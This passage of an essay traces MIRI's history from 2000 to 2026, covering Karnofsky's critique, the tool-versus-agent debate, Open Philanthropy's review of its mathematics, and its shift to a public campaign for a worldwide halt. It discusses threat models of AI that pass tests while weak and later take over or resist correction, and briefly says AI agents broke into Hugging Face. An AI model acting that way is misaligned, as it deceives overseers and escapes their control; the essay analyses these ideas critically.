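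More research would help to decide between them. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years, a tenth of what the US government budgeted for nanotechnology in 2015 alone, would significantly expand the field. But anyone who takes the danger seriously has a reason not to fund this research, because experiments showing that the technology is possible would also bring it closer. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether faster progress would be good. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, treats the low investment in the technology as a reason to consider the problem less urgent.

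Expert rejection was not conclusive either, since computer scientists also dismissed the danger from AI when MIRI first raised it. Smalley had said that scientists who call something possible usually underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are usually wrong. Drexler quoted this against him in 2003, but Drexler seems to have underestimated how long his own technology would take.

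Living cells gave people in 1986 reason to think the technology might be possible, so thinking through its consequences was reasonable. Writing detailed design rules before anyone knew what the machines would look like was less reasonable, and the rules were out of date within a few years. A prudent organisation in Foresight's position would have published the early signs it expected, such as a working nanoscale motor or a first crude factory, with a rough date and the funding needed for each. It could then have cut its spending each time a date passed without the expected sign, provided the work had received that funding.

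Watching for such signs takes little effort. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that a close observer of the field was very unlikely to be taken by surprise unless the work was secret. Phoenix thought a secret government project might succeed in as little as ten years and could hire competent but little-known scientists whose absence from the journals nobody would notice. An observer would miss such a project, but its managers could also ignore Foresight's guidelines.

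## MIRI from 2000 to 2017: a contested premise and two outside reviews

In May 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a mostly self-taught American writer on AI, rushed out a new version of the paper *Coding a Transhuman AI* in time for a Foresight Institute gathering. In July he and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its core assumption came to be that an AI far more capable than people would probably wipe them out unless researchers first worked out how to give it the right goals. Like Foresight's founders, its staff were preparing for a machine that nobody knew how to build, and few computer scientists shared their concern. In 2012 and 2016, a possible funder examined the institute at length and published its conclusions.

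### The wrong goals

According to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute originally aimed to speed up the development of AI and began to focus on the risks in 2005. Until 2006 its tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky announced that the long-term plan was to directly bring about the Singularity, the moment when machines become more intelligent than people.

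The change was more gradual than the date of 2005 suggests. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had already asked whether such a mind would help or harm people, and described how to design a benevolent one.

Karnofsky summarised the institute's mature argument in 2012 as follows. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody may build a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score, and it will do whatever earns the highest score. People will not be able to stop it. Since the things people value are a tiny part of what a machine could aim for, the rule will leave out something essential unless its designers take great care.

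In a 2013 conversation that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky described a hypothetical AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can only do so by making people happy, so it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world in smiley faces. The AI never malfunctions, but its programmers had misunderstood what they built.

If that is right, engineers cannot find the correct goals by trial and error, because the first machine strong enough to reveal a mistake will also be strong enough to stop anyone from fixing it. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the theory has to be right before anyone builds such a machine.

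For years MIRI thought it might build AGI itself as well as develop the theory. As late as October 2013, Yudkowsky summed up its mission as "just go do it" because he thought nobody else was handling the problem, though he added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement. MIRI later dropped this ambition, and Bensinger, who worked on its communications, wrote that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop".

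The institute spent most of its first twelve years attracting supporters. It ran a conference called the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking and a popular Harry Potter fan fiction in which the hero reasons like a scientist. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director from 2011, explained that the institute had lacked the money and the mathematicians to form a research team.

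### Karnofsky's case against donating

Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute. In 2012 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend it, and argued that people who cared about its mission would probably do more good by withholding their money. He presented these arguments as his personal views, not GiveWell's.

He thought that even a machine designed to be friendly would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute had a formal argument for its design and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers with decades of practice prove that a scheme is secure and then find that the proof was wrong, or that it proved the wrong thing. He called launching such a machine without experiments "the world's largest bet on a highly complex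 theory".

Karnofsky also argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. In his view, a programmer can separate calculating from acting in almost any software, and even a very intelligent program could run as a tool. It would have no wishes of its own and no reason to deceive anyone, and researchers could use it to work out how to make an agent safe. By concentrating on friendly agents, the institute might be encouraging the more dangerous approach.

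His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. He thought specialised AI might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He had made a similar complaint to Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn hoped for inventions such as "tripwires", which would shut an AI down if it behaved abnormally, but admitted that their value was hard to assess because nobody knew when they would be needed. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

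Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the idea of friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant. He also thought a carefully designed machine had a less than 10% chance of being safe. Together, these estimates imply a less than 1% chance that the theory would both matter and work. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance was worth funding when the stakes were so high. He rejected that reasoning, and so did the institute's leading figures, who thought their chances were much better than tiny.

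His remaining criticisms were about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and two of its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with its central claims. Its staff believed, without much evidence, that they were unusually rational. Its plans contained vague aims such as publishing more papers. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

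Karnofsky considered the lack of feedback loops one of the main obstacles for any nonprofit, and wanted the institute to create some. He suggested that it seek endorsements from people who were not already sympathetic, or develop harmless inventions that outsiders could recognise as good, preferably ones that would sell. Success at either would have shown that its staff were capable, but it would have been much weaker evidence that they were right about AI, since a firm can make excellent software even if its views about the future are wrong.

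### What the institute conceded

Muehlhauser read a draft and commented that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky printed the comment at the top of his post and counted it strongly in the institute's favour.

Muehlhauser said more bluntly elsewhere that, before he took over, the institute had lacked a strategic plan, proper bookkeeping and a working donor database, all of which he called "literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book". He did not think a lack of money was the reason. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

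He accepted that the institute had few impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He also accepted that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. The institute had won court judgments against two former employees over the theft but had recovered only a few thousand dollars. At least three people now checked the accounts. He replied that commercial inventions would mostly distract from the mission.

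These concessions covered failings that managers can fix and outsiders can check. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky still held that the danger was real and that specialists needed to study it.

### Would a tool be safe?

Yudkowsky's reply concentrated on tools, arguing that a program which only makes suggestions needs most of the same components as one that acts, including a model of the world, a way of searching through plans and a measure of which plans are good. Someone must specify that measure, and it can go wrong in the same way. He gave a reader's example, in which a patient asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that death is certain and close, and that its report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

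Yudkowsky argued that human approval would be a weak safeguard if people could not judge the suggestions. He imagined a tool that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer. Nobody could confirm by hand that the protein would fold as promised, so users would have to trust the answer. He also denied that software normally asks for permission, since a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval and trading programs buy shares in microseconds.

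In response to the charge of neglect, he pointed out that famous AI researchers had proposed many solutions and hardly any had hit on this one, so failing to discuss one suggestion among dozens did not show carelessness. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful than tools, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might build an agent.

He thought Karnofsky had also misunderstood the research team the institute wanted. It was meant to train people who could tell which designs were dangerous, whatever kind of AI arrived, so the case for it did not depend on one scenario. That answers part of Karnofsky's third objection, but it makes the institute harder to test than if the team had a particular theory that could be wrong, because general experts can always say that their expertise will be useful later.

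Muehlhauser was right about incentives. AI companies now sell agents because customers want the work done for them, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But AI developed differently from how the institute had pictured it. Companies train neural networks on huge amounts of data instead of writing down a utility function, and they have had years of weaker systems to experiment on, as Karnofsky wanted. He later changed his mind about how much AI risk mattered, without having to accept the institute's remedy.

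### The turn to mathematics

In November 2012 the institute held a week-long workshop on logic and probability. MIRI (2013) lists only four participants, including Paul Christiano, who later founded the organisation that METR grew out of. In December the institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations (MIRI, 2013). On its new website, it announced a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

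Muehlhauser gave several reasons for the change. He expected nobody else to do the research, and thought that some strategic questions would become clear only to people who tried to design a safe system. Technical problems also attracted very able people and interested academics more than strategy did. Other groups had taken over much of the institute's earlier work. One was the Center for Applied Rationality, which the institute had helped to start.

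Karnofsky discussed the new strategy with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in October 2013, and brought two friendly critics. They were Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there (MIRI, 2014) and now Anthropic's chief executive. Both doubted that safety had to be part of a system's design from the beginning.

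Much of their disagreement was about whether engineers could learn from systems that were not yet dangerous. Steinhardt thought an AI crude enough to confuse smiles with happiness would fail at many other things long before it threatened anyone. Amodei suggested that a large share of potentially disastrous machines might fail early in this way. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would understand the difference but not care about it. If an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and it can correct itself, but nothing in the world corrects a bad goal. Ten thousand successful trials in a simulation would be weak evidence of how a much more powerful system would behave in its first real use, because the conditions would be different.

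If Steinhardt and Amodei were right, safety researchers would have a feedback loop and would learn most by working on existing systems. Success with weak systems could create false confidence if Yudkowsky was right, and the mathematical research made most sense on his view.

In a later conversation, summarised in MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that MIRI had difficulty reaching other researchers more because of culture and communication than because its arguments were complicated. He would have started from ordinary software errors and the growing use of automated systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted such a case, but some people had not been excited by it.

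### The 2016 review

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, whose priorities included AI. It considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge, so they commissioned a review.

MIRI chose five recent papers or results, all from its main research programme, Agent Foundations. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to statements that are already true or false but would take too long to work out. For example, someone who has not calculated a distant digit of π should think it as likely to be a 5 as a 3. Standard probability theory does not handle this, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from the axioms and so gives each possible digit a probability of 0 or 1. The fifth was about how a program can reason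 reliably about programs like itself, a problem made harder by limits on proof that the logician Kurt Gödel discovered.

MIRI did not expect anyone to build an AI out of these results. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, hoped that a theory of good reasoning would help designers understand what a powerful system was doing, much as probability theory helps engineers analyse current systems.

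Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers to assess the work: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, an AI researcher at Google. It also commissioned anonymous reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One of the five results was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research mattered. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

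The advisers knew the subject well, but they were already involved in the dispute. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against MIRI's approach in 2013, while Christiano had worked with MIRI and was the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection of papers weighted towards newer staff, partly to avoid judging Christiano's own work. The outside professors had not been involved, but most knew little about the problem the mathematics was supposed to help solve.

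### "Technically nontrivial, but unimpressive"

Open Philanthropy's reviewers found the work on the whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning, which trains large neural networks, within 20 years. That was a reasonable concern, since all the leading systems of 2026 use deep learning.

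The comparison with a student may understate MIRI's productivity. The sample left out older work and a paper that Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, a higher chance than he gave any paper under review. But the five items were meant to be among MIRI's best work from an 18-month period, and MIRI had been spending more than $1.6 million a year.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal the following year. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time it had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy said one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Staff were unsure of their verdict because few people were qualified to reach one, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the least critical. They credited MIRI with describing in detail, as early as 2001, the problem of giving AI the right values,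 and with inspiring other researchers.

The staff therefore funded MIRI partly for achievements that their reviewers had not examined. They spent months evaluating mathematics they doubted, but relied on their own impressions to judge MIRI's influence on the field, which they valued. Those impressions may have been right, but the staff could have tested them by asking safety researchers what first drew them to the subject and checking for other explanations, as a process-tracing study would.

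Such a study would also have had to look for harm. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. Nobody had estimated how many people MIRI had drawn into the field or kept out of it. If it drew in twenty and kept out thirty, a list of the twenty would misrepresent its influence.

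### A forecast that fitted either result

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict the results. Soares (2016) published his predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, giving the probability that outside reviewers would call each paper bad, "meh" or good.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unexciting problem; significance debatable |
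| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Added little; one reviewer found gaps in the proofs |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive work that few computer scientists could do |

Soares's predictions were broadly right. His clearest miss was the last paper, which got a good review after he had given that only a 10% chance. The paper described an advance in software that checks mathematical proofs, so a specialist could recognise its quality without accepting MIRI's views about AI. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer wrote that the second paper had gaps that left its results unestablished but could probably be repaired. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

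MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for long discussions. Yudkowsky gave a reason in a note written before the review. He thought the ideas that eventually make AI safe would have simple cores that took about three paragraphs to explain, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think them obvious. He saw complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

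This could well be true, since some important ideas do look obvious once somebody has stated them. But if so, bad reviews are only weak evidence that MIRI had not made important progress. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that it had, and expects reviewers to be unimpressed 80% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it had not. Unimpressed reviews should then lower the observer's confidence only to 47%. If the observer expects reviewers to miss important progress 40% of the time instead of 80%, the same reviews should lower it to 31%.

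The forecast deserves some credit because Soares gave numbers before the reviews rather than an excuse afterwards. But its accuracy is poor evidence for the explanation behind it, because anyone who thought MIRI's work mediocre would have made much the same forecast.

Soares did name one result that his explanation made unlikely. He wrote that he would be very surprised if an adviser understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the first paper in the table, and still thought the paper had no bearing on the problem. One adviser's comment on the last paper came close to this. The adviser had studied "in significant detail" the question of programs that reason about themselves, and thought it unlikely to cause problems for practical AI systems. Soares agreed with most of the comment. He thought they still disagreed about how hard it would be to make powerful AI safe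 without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

### Soares's defence of the research

Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed with nearly all of one review that said the second paper added very little to what was already known, and he conceded that neither of the first two papers was compelling by itself. He thought they were important because of how they related to each other. The first showed how to assign probabilities consistently with logic, so that those of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The second showed how to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of digits in π. The simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and trying to combine them led to a more general result, which MIRI called logical induction.

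MIRI (2016) argued that this later result, logical induction, showed that the earlier papers were steps in the right direction. That is a better defence than the claim that reviewers cannot judge such work, because mathematicians can examine the result themselves. But it was not entirely new evidence. Dewey and Christiano had already reviewed the result while it was confidential, so Open Philanthropy had taken some account of it in setting the grant.

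One outside reviewer called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not suit established methods, because academics would handle the others. An adviser had pointed to a better model for research, a correction to a popular learning algorithm that tended to be overoptimistic. Soares agreed that this work was valuable, but expected other people to do it anyway. His argument is sound if the neglected questions matter, but researchers may neglect a question because they have good reason to think it unimportant.

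Soares hoped that MIRI's judgement would become easier to assess as it solved, or failed to solve, the problems it had chosen. He had set one very ambitious target, which was to complete by 2020 a theory of an ideal reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. Outsiders could check whether MIRI had met this target without sharing its taste in mathematics, but meeting it would not show that the theory made any real AI safer.

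### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of the research. He accepted that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of how an AI should reason had helped anyone fix or design a real system. The best-known such description, AIXI, defines a perfect decision-maker with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he knew of no practical use for it.

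He thought MIRI's theory, if it matured, had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI, assuming little other safety research took place. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to about 10%. He was more hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. AI companies now train their models on human feedback of this kind, although that does not show that it will keep more powerful systems safe.

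Dewey also responded to the argument that outsiders were bound to be unimpressed. If poor communication or prejudice explained the bad reviews, he would have expected them to be inaccurate and dismissive throughout. But the reviewers had mostly described the papers correctly, and some had praised the one on proof-checking software. Checking these details was a sensible way to learn more from reviews whose overall verdict was predictable. The accurate descriptions show that the reviewers understood the mathematics, but they are weaker evidence that the reviewers understood why it might matter, which is where MIRI expected them to go wrong. Dewey relied mainly on the technical advisers to judge its importance.

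He admitted that experts' indifference does not always mean much. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, was a significant advance, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. But in that case a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously had convinced him of its quality, and he had no comparable support for the AI research.

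Dewey and Soares still disagreed about early warnings. Dewey expected that if the lack of a theory left AI systems with many hidden faults, some would show up while the systems were still weak, and researchers could then turn to MIRI's approach. He accepted that the worst faults might appear only in very capable systems. Soares replied that he did not expect every flaw to be catastrophic. He thought a careful team would more likely notice that its system was unsafe but be unable to fix it. He compared this to a small choice made in the early 1970s about how the programming language C stores text. That choice was still causing security holes decades later, because too much depended on the original design by the time engineers saw the problem.

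Dewey concluded that a 10% chance was enough to justify supporting MIRI at roughly its existing size, because hardly anyone else would fund the work and funding it would show whether it was more important than it looked. This was hits-based giving on a small scale, and it commits the funder to review the work again. Around the time of the 2016 grant, an outside critic of MIRI bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would judge the research more favourably, and lost. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, almost all of it after the reviewers had called the research unimpressive.

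## MIRI from 2017 to 2026: from private research to a public campaign

While Dewey and Soares were still arguing about MIRI's mathematics, the institute had begun a second line of research that few outsiders would ever see. Most AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network in whatever direction reduces its errors. This works well, but it produces systems whose reasoning engineers did not design and cannot easily follow. From 2017 MIRI looked for another way to build capable software that people could understand from the start.

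MIRI hoped this would help with alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the immediate aim "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but a modern student need not be, because later mathematicians developed better concepts. Soares thought everyone, himself included, was still confused in this way about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

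### Private by default

In the same post Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private, releasing one only if it expected a specific benefit for safety. Its staff could not tell in advance whether an idea would also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower limits, so an engineer knows how large the error in an answer could be, but it does not make computers faster. Probability theory was central to the invention of machine learning. MIRI should publish its ideas widely if they turned out like interval arithmetic, but publishing ideas like probability theory might bring the danger closer.

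The worry had also been hindering research. Researchers avoided ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing outside the group. Soares thought MIRI would lose little by keeping its results private, since hardly anyone else used them. He compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages on electricity and magnetism that most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few lines of mathematics.

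Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from scientists elsewhere and show donors that the work deserved support, and he expected MIRI to suffer most of these effects in full. MIRI was giving up the kind of outside feedback that Karnofsky had urged it to seek in 2012. Someone who thought its ideas might speed up dangerous AI could accept that loss, but from then on only MIRI's own staff could tell whether the research was going well.

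MIRI also withdrew from public persuasion. Soares wrote that it was "simply and only" trying to make progress on alignment, because many other groups already did outreach and MIRI was better at research.

### A failure with several explanations

The staff told the public when the research went badly. At the end of 2019 they reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares's conclusion that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments.

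Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. ORS Impact was also unable that year to choose between its explanations for the absence of the treaty MacArthur had sought. Which explanation was right for MIRI mattered to everyone else working on alignment. If its researchers had carried out a good plan badly, another team might do better, but if the problem was too hard, nobody was likely to solve it in time. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about the whole field, including most other groups' proposals. But their own project had deliberately avoided mainstream methods, so its failure was weak evidence about whether those methods would work.

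Pessimism grew over the next two years. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a 2021 transcript, someone asked Yudkowsky what he would have researchers do if he could direct them all. He began with "I don't know", called the situation "incredibly grim", and said he hoped for a miracle, meaning that he would turn out to be wrong about some fact about AI.

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post whose title announced that MIRI had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy. The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was real. According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply that calls the phrase depressing, Yudkowsky argued that humanity was very probably doomed, so people should try to raise the log odds of its survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and each doubling of the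 odds adds the same amount to their logarithm. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore counts for about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. This measure gives people a reason to keep working when success looks remote, but it is a poor guide for donors, because the second increase is worth about 170 times as much as the first in expected value.

### "Shut it down"

Events in 2023 led MIRI to change its plan. Yudkowsky wrote an article for Time calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and it drew more traffic than anything else on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, took part in a forum on the subject held by US senators. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023)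 still described MIRI as a research organisation that studied the technical challenges of making AI safe. In January 2024 he announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

MIRI later explained that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly" to prevent disaster. Politicians and the public had also turned out to be more receptive than its staff expected. Bourgon still thought a political solution was very unlikely to work, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

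MIRI set out its new theory of change in its 2024 communications strategy. Its staff would tell politicians, their advisers and the public that an AI smarter than people would kill everybody if built with present knowledge. Alarmed voters would demand action, and officials who understood the argument would pass laws strong enough to stop the work. The major powers would then shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide until people knew how to make it safe. MIRI wants the ban to be temporary, and its staff think it would be tragic never to build such machines. In the meantime, they ask governments to prepare an "off switch", meaning controls on computing power that would let officials halt dangerous work if they later decided to.

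MIRI chose to be blunt. Its staff said many people at other organisations agreed with them in private but watered down the message in public, which left an opening for someone to state it plainly. They expected ordinary political bargaining to weaken a strong law until it was useless. They thought politicians would act "if and only if they come to understand" that AI would kill everyone, including the politicians' own children.

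That claim is hard to test. Dario Amodei debated these arguments with Yudkowsky in 2013 and takes the danger seriously, yet in 2026 he asked for a slowdown rather than a shutdown. MIRI could answer that Amodei has not fully understood the arguments, or that he has a company to run. But if anyone who knows the argument and rejects the conclusion counts as not understanding it, no politician's behaviour could show that MIRI was wrong about what moves politicians.

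The strategy lists things MIRI would not do, such as organising protests, building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities or promoting Yudkowsky personally. It does not name a result that would show the campaign was failing, which is the kind of exclusion Weiss had asked for. MIRI's staff admitted that they could hardly measure which articles, podcasts and interviews worked, so they tried all of them.

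### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can be sure what such a system will want. According to MIRI (2025), the book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, and interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views. Its endorsers, who agree on little else, include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, actor Whoopi Goldberg and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

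The book's readers are the closest MIRI has come to having customers, but they paid for something to read. MIRI also spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it could earn from it. MIRI's staff thought it was too early to judge the book's effects with confidence, but they noticed that journalists now routinely mentioned the possibility of AI escaping human control and that strangers seemed to know more about the subject.

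Researchers can test persuasion better by asking people what they think before and after they hear an argument. A survey at Soares's Harvard talk about the book used this method, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists it among the quarter's successes. But the audience had chosen to hear Soares, and views recorded at the end of an evening may not last. MIRI could fix both problems by showing different articles to randomly chosen people and questioning them again months later. This would give it a feedback loop for the first step of its theory. In December 2025, almost two years after the change of strategy, MIRI was still planning to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

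MIRI has less evidence of its influence on officials, and most of it is self-reported. Several members of Congress told its staff that the book had influenced them, and MIRI found its conversations with policymakers more productive than a year earlier. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher, spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how to verify limits on AI. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the existential threat from AI and called for international co-operation, but complained of "no serious discussion" of the threat among his colleagues.

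MacArthur's grantees reached a similar point with nuclear weapons. Officials listened to them and praised their advice, but no treaty followed. MIRI's theory adds a step that MacArthur left out, winning over the public first, and this may lead to a different result. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes two ways in which alarm might slow AI. In one, anger about many different harms builds a coalition that makes it politically risky to side with the companies. In the other, a government recognises the risk of extinction and acts on it. MIRI originally aimed for the second. Since 2026 it has also published a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content in the hope that readers drawn by those subjects will also read about extinction risk.

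### A treaty on paper

MIRI's technical governance team works on what governments would need to sign if they wanted a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four possible futures, including a lightly regulated one much like the present and one in which countries hold each other back with threats of sabotage. It concludes that only a future with an off switch and a halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

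In November 2025 the team published a model agreement that would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not exist.

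A post on the blog of MIRI's governance team suggests that the computing power needed to match an existing AI system may fall 60-fold in a year. At that rate, a fixed limit on computing power that stops a training run today would let it through within months. The agreement therefore restricts research as well as computers, although counting chips is much easier than policing ideas.

The team has also written about how to detect secret training runs spread over many sites and how to confirm that chips are not training a forbidden system. This part of MIRI's work is the easiest to improve by trial and error, because engineers can build a monitoring device and ask colleagues to try to fool it. It would be useful for a slowdown as well as a halt, so its value does not depend entirely on whether MIRI is right about extinction.

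### What donors' approval shows

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It had a new strategy and did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund a campaign. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, matched $1.6 million of that, for a total of $3.4 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

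This result is hard to interpret as a market signal. The public appeal missed its target by more than 40%, yet it was the most successful in MIRI's history. In 2018, when its research was secret and it had no bestseller, MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 donors. Seven years later, after a bestseller and millions of views, it had almost the same number of donors, but more than half were new and the group as a whole gave nearly twice as much. Moskovitz then gave more than five times as much as all of them combined.

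MIRI's history shows that donors' approval can reveal little about whether research is working. MIRI passed the final target of its 2017 fundraiser just as it was starting the research that would later fail (MIRI 2017). In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and that December its leaders announced that they had given up on the research. Donors could not have known that it was failing, because MIRI was keeping the results private. They can see the public campaign, which is an improvement, but neither they nor MIRI's staff can see whether it lowers the risk.

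In a comment on MIRI's 2025 appeal, a reader asked which past projects had been "home runs" and how anyone could tell. A member of staff, giving a personal opinion, called the early mathematical research and the book slam dunks, and thought the failed research push had been the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing. When asked how an outsider should estimate the chances of future projects, the same person could not say. MIRI wanted donors who would back a range of unusual experiments in the hope of an occasional big success, an approach called hits-based giving that works only if someone can recognise the successes. It accepted that others would prefer to put their money elsewhere.

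Donors who already share MIRI's beliefs hardly need to measure its effect. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. At Sempere's strictest threshold of $5.4 million per basis point, this spending would be good value if it cut the risk of extinction by about 1.5 basis points (0.015 percentage points). If a halt would remove the risk completely, someone who puts the risk at 50% needs to believe only that MIRI raises the chance of a halt by 0.03 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 1% needs to believe in an increase of 1.5 points. Nobody could detect a change of 0.03 points, so the $10 million mainly shows what Moskovitz believed about AI and about MIRI.

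### Are the founders too sure?

Yudkowsky and Soares have changed their minds about major questions. In 2000 Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. For years he doubted that neural networks would lead to powerful AI. Until about 2020 he and Soares hoped that MIRI could help solve alignment in time, and until 2023 they had little hope of a political solution.

MIRI's leaders still believe that failure means extinction. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* reported that Soares put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 50%. He had not paid into his pension for a decade. He did not think this outcome was inevitable, and wanted governments to stop the training of general-purpose systems while researchers continued to work on specialised ones, such as AI for cancer research.

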